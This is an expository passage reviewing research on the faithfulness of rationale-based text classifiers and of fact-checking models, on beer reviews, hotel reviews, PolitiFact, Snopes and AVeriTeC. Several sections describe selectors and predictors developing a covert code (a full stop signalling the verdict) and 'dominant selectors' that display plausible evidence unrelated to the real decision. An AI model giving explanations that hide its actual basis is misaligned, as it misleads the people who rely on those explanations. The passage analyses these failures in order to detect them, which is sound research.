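One review gives five stars for appearance and praises "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Suppose the selector picks those six words, the predictor outputs 4.5 stars (0.9 after rescaling), and the constants are λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.002. The error adds 0.010 to the loss, the six words add 0.006, and one start and one stop add 0.004, for a total of 0.020. Six isolated words leading to the same rating would have twelve starts and stops, and the loss would be 0.040.

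Ideally, training would minimise the average cost over all possible selections. But a review of average length, 145 words, has 2¹⁴⁵ of them, or about 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few selections per review and estimate the direction in which to adjust the selector:

selector gradient ≈ average of [cost × ∂ log p(*z* | *x*) / ∂θ]

Here p(*z* | *x*) is the probability the selector gave the sampled selection, and θ is the selector's parameters. Moving θ against this gradient makes high-loss selections less likely relative to low-loss ones. The predictor gets an ordinary update from the same samples.

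To check the selections, Lei and colleagues used 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence discussed. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3 per cent came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1 per cent for smell and 80.2 per cent for palate. A baseline that picked words by attention weight scored 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3 per cent respectively. Their system did well given that it never had the annotators' marks, but any word from the right sentence counted as correct, even if it expressed no opinion.

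Later systems mostly predict "positive" or "negative" instead of a rating, and replace the sampled gradient with a smooth approximation, but the selector and predictor still depend on each other. The predictor learns only from the text the selector picks, and the selector learns which words are useful only through the predictor. Early choices can therefore become fixed. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, followed one such system on beer reviews. After about 100 passes through the data, the selector changed only about two words per review from one training step to the next. Accuracy on the training reviews kept rising, but accuracy on validation reviews and agreement with human annotators had stopped improving.

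### Training them separately

FRESH, which Jain and colleagues built from separately trained parts, removes this mutual dependence. It scores each word's importance using an ordinary classifier's attention weights or its gradients (measures of how sensitive the classifier's output is to each word). It then selects either the highest-scoring words or the continuous passage with the highest total score. FRESH never uses the predictor's errors to train the selector, so training cannot establish a private code between them.

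The table compares the best variant of FRESH with the best variant of joint training on five tasks. Scores are macro F1, averaged over several training runs.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
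| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Checking answers against a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH leads on every task except news topics, and its scores vary much less between runs. On single sentences, runs of the joint system that differed only in their random starting point scored anywhere from 0.47 to 0.84, while the best version of FRESH stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Jain and colleagues also had to impose the intended length for the comparison, because jointly trained selectors tended to drift towards keeping everything or nothing.

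### Why unselected text cannot affect the predictor

In both designs, the verdict on a review *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* is the selector and *f* is the predictor. This guarantees that two reviews with the same selected text get the same verdict, whatever else they contain. The guarantee holds for a predictor of any size or complexity, and we can be sure of it without understanding how the predictor works.

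Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion" and count it as the design's unique advantage. The guarantee holds only if the developer removes the unselected words before the predictor begins to combine words, for instance by replacing the unselected ones with zeros. Inside a modern language model, the numbers that represent a word soon absorb information from the surrounding words, so hiding the unselected words after the predictor has processed the full review hides very little.

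But the argument covers only the predictor *f*, and the verdict comes from *f*(*g*(*x*)), which also depends on the selector *g*. The selector's choice of words can carry information that the words themselves lack. There are about 10¹⁹ ways to select 14 words from a review of 145. The selector needs only two groups of selections that the predictor can tell apart to transmit a two-way verdict.

### How a full stop can carry a verdict

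Suppose there are 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and every one contains a full stop and a comma. The selector shows the predictor only one punctuation mark from each review. It shows a full stop for 80 per cent of the positive reviews and 20 per cent of the negative ones, and a comma for the rest.

| | Full stop shown | Comma shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 400 | 100 | 500 |
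| Negative reviews | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A predictor that answers "positive" when the selector picks a full stop and "negative" when it picks a comma gets 800 of the 1,000 reviews right, although punctuation carries no sentiment in these reviews. Every review contains a full stop, so its presence leaves the probability of a positive label at 50 per cent, but that probability rises to 80 per cent when the selector picks it. All the predictor's information about the label therefore comes from the selector's choice, which the selector could only have made by extracting something about the label from the rest of the review.

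The certificate of exclusion still holds because the predictor used only the full stop. The evidence is therefore faithful by the narrow definition, but a reader would learn nothing from it about the beer or why the system gave its verdict.

Joint training can strengthen the pattern. Once the predictor treats a full stop as a positive sign, the selector lowers its loss by choosing full stops in more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones. The penalties don't prevent this. With the constants from the earlier example, the penalty is 0.005 for one punctuation mark and 0.010 for the phrase about the ruby colour. Many later systems aim for a fixed share of the text instead of the shortest selection, but a selector can just as easily include a full stop among ten other words.

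Liu and colleagues report a case in which a jointly trained system correctly labelled a review as positive about a beer's appearance but selected only a full stop as evidence. The review described the beer as murky and honey-coloured, with a low head. They call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how often.

They also used a version of the beer data from which Lei and colleagues had removed misleading correlations. Most research on spurious clues looks for them in the data, such as the word "horror" in film reviews. But a full stop becomes informative only after the selector has made its choices, so cleaning the data cannot remove this kind of clue.

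### A predictor trained on a random tenth of each review

To show how little a predictor needs, Liu and colleagues removed prediction accuracy from the selector's training objective. They kept only the penalties that control the length and scatter of the selection, so the selector picked an arbitrary 10 per cent of each review. A predictor trained to judge smell from these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews.

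To check whether a tenth of a review contains enough sentiment to predict the label, Liu and colleagues gave the same fragments to the predictor trained on full reviews. Its accuracy was only about 58 per cent. They conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the other predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label.

The 95 per cent accuracy was measured on the training reviews. Liu and colleagues report validation accuracy only as a plotted curve, without giving the number in the text, and write that the predictor "does not generalize well". The two sets also have different baselines. The training set has 15,169 reviews of each label, so guessing gives 50 per cent, but 6,579 of the 8,797 validation reviews are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 75 per cent.

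The poor validation result fits memorisation better than a signal from the selector. In the full-stop example, the selector would process new reviews the same way as old ones, so the predictor's 80 per cent accuracy would carry over. With a random tenth, the selector never received feedback about labels, so nothing trained it to choose differently for positive and negative reviews. Its choices might slightly favour one label by accident, but that link would also persist in new reviews.

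A network can memorise a review's label without learning anything about smell. About fourteen words are usually enough to identify a review, so the network can store the label that goes with a fragment containing "plantains", "cilantro" and "pepper". The stored labels are useless for reviews the network was not trained on.

Liu and colleagues do mention overfitting, which covers memorisation, and attribute it to the simplicity of meaningless patterns. They are also right mathematically that selection can make a previously uninformative word informative, but this experiment doesn't show that happening. It shows that high training accuracy doesn't prove the evidence is meaningful, which is a useful warning. The full-text predictor had never trained on fragments, so its poor score of 58 per cent may partly reflect unfamiliar input rather than missing sentiment.

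Another experiment separates the explanations a little further. Liu, Deng and colleagues trained a predictor on random fragments of reviews to judge appearance, but drew new fragments on every pass through the data. After 300 passes they froze the predictor and trained a selector to work with it. The system "does not work at all", they report. They blame noise, because about 82 per cent of the words in an average review have nothing to do with the beer's appearance. (The random text that served the invasive-species classifiers so well came in whole sentences.)

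A predictor that relies on memorisation would fail in the same way, because fragments that change on every pass give it much less to memorise. But the two experiments used different aspects of the beer and training procedures. A direct test would be to train one predictor on fixed random fragments and another on fragments redrawn on every pass, then compare them on a balanced set of new reviews.

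Hotel reviews provide better evidence that joint training produces odd predictors. Liu, Deng and colleagues gave trained predictors the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and accuracy was sometimes much lower than with the selector's choices. A private code between selector and predictor would cause this drop, because human annotators don't use it. The researchers' explanation, that the predictor had adapted to a narrow range of phrases and handled everything else badly, would also account for the drop.

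### Training against an attacker

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose adding a third network, which they call an attacker. Like the selector, it receives the reviews and picks some of the text, but it is trained to make the predictor give the wrong label.

If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, an attacker can flip the verdict on a negative review just by selecting a full stop. This is harder if the predictor relies on real praise for the smell, because a review that criticizes the smell often contains no such praise. Text that flips the verdict may therefore be meaningless.

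Training alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker learns to pick text that gets the wrong label from the current predictor.
2. The selector and predictor train together as usual, and the predictor also learns to answer 50–50 on whatever the attacker picked.

An obvious worry is that negative reviews sometimes contain real praise. The attacker would find it, and the predictor would learn to distrust good evidence. Liu and colleagues calculate how much harm this could do. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain phrase and P₂ the share of negative ones, with equal numbers of each. If the selector always picks the phrase in positive reviews and the attacker always picks it in negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it is positive settles at:

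confidence = 1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

A phrase that appears in every positive review and a fifth of the negative ones scores 0.92. A phrase equally common in both scores 0.75, which still produces a positive verdict. Liu and colleagues take this as reassurance that good evidence survives.

The same calculation applies to the full stop, which is also equally common in positive and negative reviews. A selector that picked it only in positive reviews could therefore keep the predictor's confidence at 0.75 despite the attacker. Selecting real praise would give a lower loss, so the remedy discourages this code but does not rule it out.

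On beer reviews, the predictors do not seem to have ended up in this worst case. Attacks succeeded about half the time with the remedy, whereas the success rate without it was very high. A predictor that still relied on the full stop would have failed almost every time. However, these rates come from the attacker that trained alongside the predictor, and a new attacker might find patterns that this one missed. A successful attack also does not prove that the text was meaningless. In a negative review of a beer's smell, the attacker may have picked real praise for its taste.

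Liu and colleagues judged the remedy mainly by how closely the selected words matched those marked by human annotators. F1 rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine comparisons on beer reviews (three aspects at three selection lengths). But each score came from a single training run, all with the same random seed. Liu, Deng and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, later repeated the comparison and reported how much the scores varied between runs. They also tested their own remedy, which randomly swaps some of the selected words for unselected ones during training so that the predictor trains on more varied text.

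| Reviews | Ordinary joint training | With attacker | With random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 (2.1) | 67.1 (1.3) | 72.0 (1.5) |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 (10.4) | 67.6 (2.5) | 70.0 (3.1) |
| Beer, palate | 51.2 (4.0) | 55.8 (4.1) | 59.9 (4.7) |
| Hotel, location | 52.6 (1.9) | 53.1 (2.2) | 56.1 (0.4) |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 (1.4) | 47.1 (1.5) | 48.0 (0.6) |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 (0.8) | 36.5 (0.7) | 38.3 (0.7) |

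(F1 agreement with human annotators, with standard deviations in brackets. All systems selected about 15 per cent of the text.)

The attacker's advantage is now much smaller. It exceeds two points only for palate, and in most rows it is well within the variation between runs. A single run can be very misleading, since the standard deviation for smell is 10.4. Random swaps do better throughout, though this is the new method that the paper was written to promote.

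Agreement with annotators is a weak way to detect private codes on beer reviews. Of the 936 reviews annotated for appearance, 923 are positive, and the other two aspects are nearly as lopsided. A selector that picked real praise from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones would therefore get an excellent score. On the annotated hotel reviews, which are evenly balanced, the attacker improved agreement by less than one point.

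### The selector as the real classifier

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, dispute that this design explains itself. Their argument starts with a system that is easy to build. It has an ordinary classifier trained on full reviews, a selector that picks the first word of a review if this classifier answers "positive" and the first two words if it answers "negative", and a predictor trained on the selected words.

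The predictor only has to count to two to match the original classifier's accuracy. The design's guarantees about unselected text all still hold. But a network that nobody can interpret makes the actual decision before any text is selected.

A reader would notice the trick if every explanation were one or two opening words, so Zheng and colleagues disguise it. Their next selector picks the three most positive words if the hidden classifier outputs "positive", and the three most negative if it outputs "negative". Most people would find its selections very reasonable. Finally, a single neural network could learn to imitate both the hidden classifier and the selection rule, and it would then look like any other selector.

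The disguised version is more troubling than the full stop because the evidence is plausible. In a mixed review, the selector first decides on a label, then shows the reader praise or complaints to match, and the reader can't tell why it chose that label. Zheng and colleagues think a selector should instead collect the evidence for every label impartially and leave the decision to the predictor. Checking this would require understanding the selector.

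One earlier remedy adds a network trained to predict the label from the text the selector leaves out, and penalises the selector when that network succeeds. This forces the selector to include all the useful text. Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector can do so and still add its one-word or two-word signal, which the predictor then uses while ignoring the rest. The longer evidence would make the system look more credible without changing what the predictor relies on.

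They also tested two jointly trained systems on sentences from film reviews, with five grades of sentiment. They replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases in which the prediction stayed the same. The selected words still changed in 33.5 per cent of these cases for one system and 22.6 per cent for the other. In the less stable system, over 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

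Graduate students with machine-learning experience then saw ten of a system's real selections and tried to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, where guessing would give about 40.

These tests show that the selectors are hard to predict, but not that they signal verdicts. Most of the changes involved a single word. If several words in a sentence could support the verdict, a small edit may change which one the selector picks without any hidden code. The systems were also poor classifiers, with accuracies of 47.3 and 43.3 per cent, so better ones might behave differently. The constructed example doesn't depend on any of this and is the stronger part of the case.

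This concern applies to FRESH as well. FRESH trains its selector and predictor separately, which removes the feedback that would reward them for communicating through meaningless words. But the classifier that scores the words has the whole document and has already worked out a label, so its scores may depend on that label. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot readily say why FRESH selects a particular snippet or how the predictor uses it. People given only FRESH's snippets from film reviews usually identified the right label, so the system does not rely on punctuation alone. However, the classifier could still have settled on a label first and then selected a few meaningful words that fit it.

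So the guarantee is most useful when the predictor does the harder part of the task. Knowing the predictor's input explains a good deal if the selector mainly removes irrelevant text and the predictor classifies what remains, but very little if the selector has already determined the label. The design allows either case.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, call the second case a "dominant selector" and avoid it by replacing select-then-predict with a single model that classifies the complete text and scores every word for each possible label. To train the scores, they fade out the low-scoring words in one copy of the text and the high-scoring words in another. Training favors scores for which the model still predicts the right label from the first copy but not from the second. They never train the model to classify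 these altered copies, so it cannot learn a code for them.

This answers the objection, but the classifier now has access to the whole text, so a low-scoring word may still have influenced the verdict. We again need deletion tests to find out whether a brewery's name had an effect.

### Small selectors that learn from a large one

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, attribute the poor results of joint training in small models to a circular dependency: the selector needs a competent predictor to guide it, and the predictor needs sensible selections to learn from. They therefore train a large selector and predictor first. A small pair then learns partly from the correct labels and partly by imitating the large pair's selections and predictions.

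They tested this on IMDb film reviews, with selections of about 10 per cent of the text and ten training runs for each system.

| Model | Full text | Joint training, 10% of text | With a large teacher, 10% of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (the teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Very small | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

Both small models did better when they had a teacher and read a tenth of the text than when they read all of it without a teacher. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's selections contain predictive patterns that the small models had failed to find. But the comparison favours the selecting models because the full-text models had no teacher. Training the full-text models to imitate the large model's predictions might have raised their scores too.

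Dai and Goebel accept that a selector and predictor can still develop a covert channel. They argue that imitation limits the danger, because a small selector that must follow its teacher has less room to develop a code of its own. This seems right for codes that would arise in the small selector and predictor. But if the teacher already uses a code, the small selector will learn it. They recognise that the teacher therefore has to be checked first.

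They measure success by accuracy at a fixed selection length and reject agreement with human annotators as an objective standard. They point out that if a model bases a cancer diagnosis on the name of the hospital, that name is the right evidence to display, because readers who see it will know not to trust the diagnosis. An annotator would mark it as wrong. But their own measure can reward uninformative evidence, since a selector that encoded every correct verdict in a full stop would achieve a perfect score.

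## Fact-checking: verdicts reached without the claim or without the evidence

A fact-checking model takes a claim and some evidence as input, whereas the predictor in a select-then-predict system takes only the selected text. Researchers can therefore remove either the claim or the evidence and measure how well the fact-checking model does with the other.

In a retrieve-then-verify system, the verifier has to compare the claim with the retrieved documents, because the same document can support one claim and refute another. Here is an invented case with two claims about a bridge and two documents that give different opening dates:

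| | Document giving 1932 | Document giving 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: the bridge opened in 1932 | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: the bridge opened in 1934 | Refuted | Supported |

A verifier that compares the dates gets all four pairs right. A claim-only model gives each claim the same verdict whichever document comes with it, so it gets at most two pairs right. An evidence-only model does no better. Real datasets are seldom this balanced. If most claims about miracle cures are false, for example, a claim-only model can learn to answer "refuted" to all of them. (Researchers run the same test on contracts, where they call it a hypothesis-only test.)

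### Search snippets without the claim

In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) used 13,581 claims from PolitiFact and 5,069 from Snopes, two American fact-checking websites. The evidence for each claim was the top ten snippets from a Google search for it. They tried three types of model: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees based on word counts; an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes text word by word; and BERT, a pretrained language model. They trained each type on the claims alone, on the snippets alone and on both.

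| Model | PolitiFact: claim | PolitiFact: evidence | PolitiFact: both | Snopes: claim | Snopes: evidence | Snopes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| BERT | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |

(All scores are macro F1.)

PolitiFact grades claims on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire!", and no grade covers more than a fifth of the claims, so random guessing would score about 0.17. BERT did best on PolitiFact when given only the snippets, scoring 0.359, and adding the claim lowered its score to 0.292. In the other five comparisons, adding the claim to the snippets changed the score by less than 0.01.

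Hansen and colleagues conclude that such models do not learn to reason about the claim and the evidence together. They point out that searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same evidence, and a model given only the evidence would then have to give both claims the same verdict.

These scores don't show that a model with both inputs ignores the claim, because the evidence-only model was trained separately. BERT trained on both inputs seems to have made little use of the evidence. Its PolitiFact score was close to that of the claim-only version, and it fell very little when Hansen and colleagues removed the snippets one after another. The LSTM scored almost the same as BERT with both inputs (0.294 against 0.292), but its score fell much more as they removed the snippets. Two models with nearly equal scores could therefore depend on the evidence to very different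 degrees.

Even an evidence-only model isn't fully cut off from the claim. The claim was the Google search query, so the choice of snippets could pass on information about it, much as the choice of a full stop did in the beer reviews. Many of the snippets also contained the answer in plain words, so no such code was needed.

### Search results that contain the answer

Once a fact-checking organisation has published its verdict on a claim, anyone who searches for the claim may find that verdict. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, use the term "leaked evidence" for information that did not exist until somebody had checked the claim. For example, the collection that Hansen and colleagues used included a claim that Google Earth had found an SOS from a woman stranded on a desert island, and a snippet from another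 fact-checking site began "The Truth: The story is a hoax". Hansen and colleagues had excluded results from the website where each claim came from, but other organisations check the same claims, and ordinary websites repeat the verdicts. A Pinterest page, for instance, described a story about the singer Merle Haggard's will as fake news.

Glockner and colleagues searched the snippets for the web addresses of fact-checking sites and for words such as "hoax" and "debunk". The search flagged 11,267 of 16,244 misinformation claims (69 per cent) as having leaked evidence. They then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims by hand, and found leaked evidence for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the unflagged ones. If both samples were representative, the true share is about 77 per cent.

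To measure the effect on verdicts, Glockner and colleagues trained BERT on the snippets alone, this time including their titles. On PolitiFact it reached a macro F1 of 0.597 for claims with leaked evidence and 0.221 for the others. Widely covered claims might be easier, so the researchers also took 2,103 claims that had both leaked and unleaked snippets and tested the model on each kind of snippet separately. It scored 0.585 with the leaked snippets and 0.259 with the unleaked ones. A model given only the claim scored roughly 0.30 on the same claims, so the unleaked snippets predicted the verdict slightly less well than the claim's own wording did.

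Macro F1 barely changed on Snopes, where 353 of the 481 claims in the same comparison were false. But with leaked snippets the model recognised 94 per cent of the false claims, up from 74 per cent, and only 14 per cent of the true ones, down from 33 per cent. It had apparently learned that signs of a fact-check usually mean the claim is false.

A classifier that relies on the sentence "The story is a hoax" and displays it has given faithful evidence that a reader can follow up quickly. But it has only repeated somebody else's verdict, which it could not do for a new claim. For example, before anyone checked the false claim that half a million sharks might die to make a COVID-19 vaccine, no document would have existed saying that vaccines would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers had to find out why people believed the claim, and showed that it rested on a wrong assumption about an ingredient.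 Glockner and colleagues examined how professionals had refuted 75 such claims. In 49 cases, the refutation depended on knowing the source or reasoning behind the claim. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20.

Kelk, Basseri and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Automatic Fake News Detection*, suspected that models might take a different shortcut by responding to the emotional style of fake news instead of its content. They removed some of the style from claims and snippets, for example by deleting very common words or keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives. In another version, they added a measure of emotional intensity to the model. They then subtracted BERT's score with the evidence alone from its score with the claim and the evidence, so a positive difference means that the claim helped.

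On Snopes, keeping only nouns, verbs and adjectives raised the score with both claim and evidence from 0.295 to 0.340, and the difference between that score and the evidence-only score rose from −0.003 to 0.046. Deleting common words produced a similar difference, 0.043, but this is less encouraging because it came mostly from a fall in the evidence-only score, from 0.298 to 0.261, while the score with both inputs rose by only 0.009. On PolitiFact, adding the claim did not help in any version. Leaked answers may be part of the reason, since "hoax" is a noun and none of these filters remove it.

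### Claude with no evidence, weak evidence and annotated evidence

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer dataset, AVeriTeC, designed to keep out leaked evidence. One annotator takes a claim from a published fact-check and rewords it so that it makes sense alone. A second writes questions and answers that settle the claim, using web pages that predate the claim. A third chooses a verdict using only those questions and answers. If the second and third annotators disagree, others repeat the work, and the organisers discard the claim if the disagreement remains.

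Some verdicts leaked anyway through the web pages that the organisers supplied for each claim in their competition. The organisers discovered that some of these collections included human fact-checks of the claims participants had to judge, and released a new version without those articles. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) examined the annotators' sources and established a reliable publication date for 2,232 answers. Of these, 419 (18.8 per cent) came from pages published after the claim. A later page may not contain the verdict, but using it breaks the rule meant to prevent leaks.

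Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) used AVeriTeC for a removal test with a much stronger model in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt under three conditions: with no evidence, with weak evidence and with the annotated evidence. The weak evidence came from TF-IDF, a simple search method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. They repeated the test on ClimateCheck, which pairs claims about climate from social media with scientific abstracts. The percentages correspond to these numbers of correct verdicts:

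| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| Weak | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Annotated | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

With the annotated evidence, Claude therefore got four more verdicts right on AVeriTeC and one more on ClimateCheck. Even the gain of four could easily be chance. In the most favourable case, the evidence corrected four verdicts and spoiled none, and four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. Usmanova and colleagues also regard differences below about five percentage points as too small to separate from labelling errors, so the gain of one on ClimateCheck is too small to count.

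Claude must have got at least 43 of the AVeriTeC claims right both with annotated evidence and without any (51 + 55 − 63 = 43). For those claims, a reader could see a correct verdict next to excellent evidence, although Claude would have given the same verdict without it. This does not prove that Claude ignored the evidence, because it may have had two adequate grounds for the same answer, like the *Saltlight* classifier with two usable clues.

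The loss from weak evidence on AVeriTeC is far too large to be due to chance. When given poor passages, Claude misjudged at least 27 claims that it had judged correctly with no evidence. The loss of five on ClimateCheck is less certain, since by the same coin calculation, chance alone would produce such a loss at least one time in sixteen.

The number of correct verdicts lost to weak evidence depends on how bad the evidence is and on how Claude handles it. Usmanova and colleagues argue that the gap between weak and annotated evidence comes from retrieval and cannot come from Claude's reasoning, because the model was the same throughout. Better retrieval would certainly have helped, but a verifier that recognised the passages as useless and relied on what it already knew would have kept most of its 51 correct verdicts.

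Some of the lost verdicts may not have been mistakes. Usmanova and colleagues print prompts for two Llama models, which instruct the models to answer "not enough information" if the evidence is insufficient. If Claude followed the same instruction, it was right to give that answer when the passages were irrelevant, but the scoring would still have counted it as wrong for any claim recorded as supported or refuted. The paper gives only Claude's accuracy and F1 in this test, so we can't tell how many lost verdicts were of this kind.

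In a further experiment, Claude could ask for a second search before giving a verdict, and it did so for 16 of the AVeriTeC claims. It got 30 claims right overall, six more than with a single search but 21 fewer than with no evidence.

Weak evidence sometimes raises accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, a less capable model, rose from 64.0 to 70.8 per cent on AVeriTeC with evidence from a similar word-matching search. On ClimateCheck, the same kind of search lowered its accuracy from 53.9 to 34.5 per cent. A social media post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares almost no words with a scientific abstract, and the top five TF-IDF results on ClimateCheck contained only about 8 per cent of the relevant abstracts. Bad evidence can also lower accuracy more when a model already knows a lot, which may be why Claude lost accuracy on AVeriTeC while Llama gained.

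### Wording, memory and general knowledge

Claude got 51 of 63 claims right with no evidence to check them against, partly because the verdicts are unevenly split. About 60 per cent of AVeriTeC claims are false, so a program that always answered "refuted" would get around 38 right.

Some verdicts can also be predicted from a claim's wording alone. Usmanova and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on word counts from ClimateCheck claims, without any abstracts. It scored 60.2 per cent on the test set, where random labels scored 34.9. The two leading systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition searched for evidence but scored only 37.0 and 39.7 per cent. The word-count model also matched Claude's accuracy when Claude was given weak evidence, although Claude's figure comes from a smaller sample.

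Claude may also have memorised the published fact-checks. Every AVeriTeC claim comes from a fact-checking organisation's article, and the newest claims date from August 2023, so the articles were probably online long before Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8. The usual precaution against leaks, which *ClaimCheck* (2025) takes, is to limit the web search to documents older than the claim. This keeps the professional fact-check out of the search results but not out of the model's training data. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in a related dataset, where only 22 test claims were newer than the training data of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

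However, a model can reach a correct verdict without evidence even if it has never seen a fact-check of the claim. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) looked at claims whose fact-checks appeared after the models' training data ended. Some concerned old events or established policies, so the training data could already contain the relevant facts. Others were new, but a model could settle them by combining several older facts. The same explanation seems natural for correct verdicts on many ClimateCheck claims, since textbooks and encyclopaedias cover the basic science of climate change.

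Whether Claude remembered the fact-check or the underlying facts makes little difference to someone who wants to know why it gave a verdict, because in both cases it did not need the displayed evidence. The difference matters more for predicting how well Claude will judge new claims. Its general knowledge will still help with many of them, but there will be no published fact-checks yet for it to remember.

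Claude had the same memory in all three conditions, so memory cannot explain the drop to 24 correct verdicts. The weak passages often prevented it from giving the right answer, regardless of what it knew.

### Measuring the effect of each piece of evidence

Hansen and colleagues compared separately trained models, and Usmanova and colleagues replaced all the evidence at once. In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) keep one trained verifier and remove different combinations of evidence from its input. One of their methods, SHAP, credits each piece of evidence with the average change it makes when added to the others.

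Suppose a verifier gives the label "refuted" a probability of 0.60 with no evidence, 0.80 with passage A, 0.62 with passage B and 0.84 with both. Passage A adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.22 when it comes after B, so its credit is 0.21. Passage B adds 0.02 or 0.04, for a credit of 0.03. The remaining 0.60 belongs to neither passage:

0.84 = 0.60 + 0.21 + 0.03

Bussotti and colleagues call this remainder the claim/baseline component. On AVeriTeC, it was the largest part of the prediction for two smaller verifiers they had trained on the task, whichever label the verifiers predicted. The remainder combines the effect of the claim with any bias the verifier has toward one label, so it doesn't isolate reliance on the claim.

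When one of these verifiers, RoBERTa, labeled a Wikipedia claim "refuted", most of the credit went to relevant evidence, but when it labeled a claim "supported", nearly all the credit stayed in the remainder. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that it may output "supported" whenever it finds nothing to refute the claim. A reader who saw a supporting sentence next to such a verdict would naturally assume that the sentence had produced it.

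### Wrong verdicts with the right evidence

A verifier can also receive all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong verdict. Overall accuracy doesn't separate this failure from a bad search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) follows the annotated evidence through each stage of a fact-checking system. The study used 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER (the Wikipedia dataset by Thorne and colleagues) and FEVER's harder successor, FEVER 2.0. The verifier, a 9-billion-parameter language model called Qwen 3.5, received at most eight passages per claim.

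Pavlíček and colleagues ran the system on two sets of collections. The small ones contained only annotated evidence, so almost any search would find the right passages. The full ones contained about 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web pages. The table counts the errors that the basic system, which searches once, made on claims with annotated evidence.

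| What happened to the annotated evidence | Errors, small collections | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but it did not make the final selection | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to give a usable reply | 4 | 2 |
| The verifier received all of it, and the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
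| Total | 62 | 90 |

The verifier had the complete annotated evidence in 56 of the 62 errors with the small collections and in 20 of the 90 with the full collections. The first share is a poor guide to how often fact-checkers misjudge evidence in normal use, because the small collections had removed nearly every other source of error. The count of 20 may be too high, because for AVeriTeC's full collection Pavlíček and colleagues could check only that some text from each cited page had reached the verifier, and that text may have been the wrong paragraph.

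The program's safety rules, rather than the language model, caused some of the 56 errors. In 33 of the errors, the system answered "not enough information" when the recorded verdict was "supported" or "refuted". The verifier chose that answer in 15 of these cases. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict and a safety rule overturned it. Ten of the overturned verdicts had been correct. One rule, meant to catch misattributed quotations, reacted to verbs of speaking. It treated "states" in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" as such a verb and cancelled a correct verdict.

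Another claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The verifier received a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but gave the verdict "supported". A safety rule detected the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information". The user would have received the wrong label even though the evidence and the model's assessment of it were correct.

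Some of the 15 refusals are debatable, because what a dataset counts as an error can reflect a stricter standard of proof. When the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, the verifier did not count this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. The annotators did, but a film can be both, much as the FEVER annotators thought Shakira could be both Colombian and Canadian. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site, but the verifier still required evidence about the event itself.

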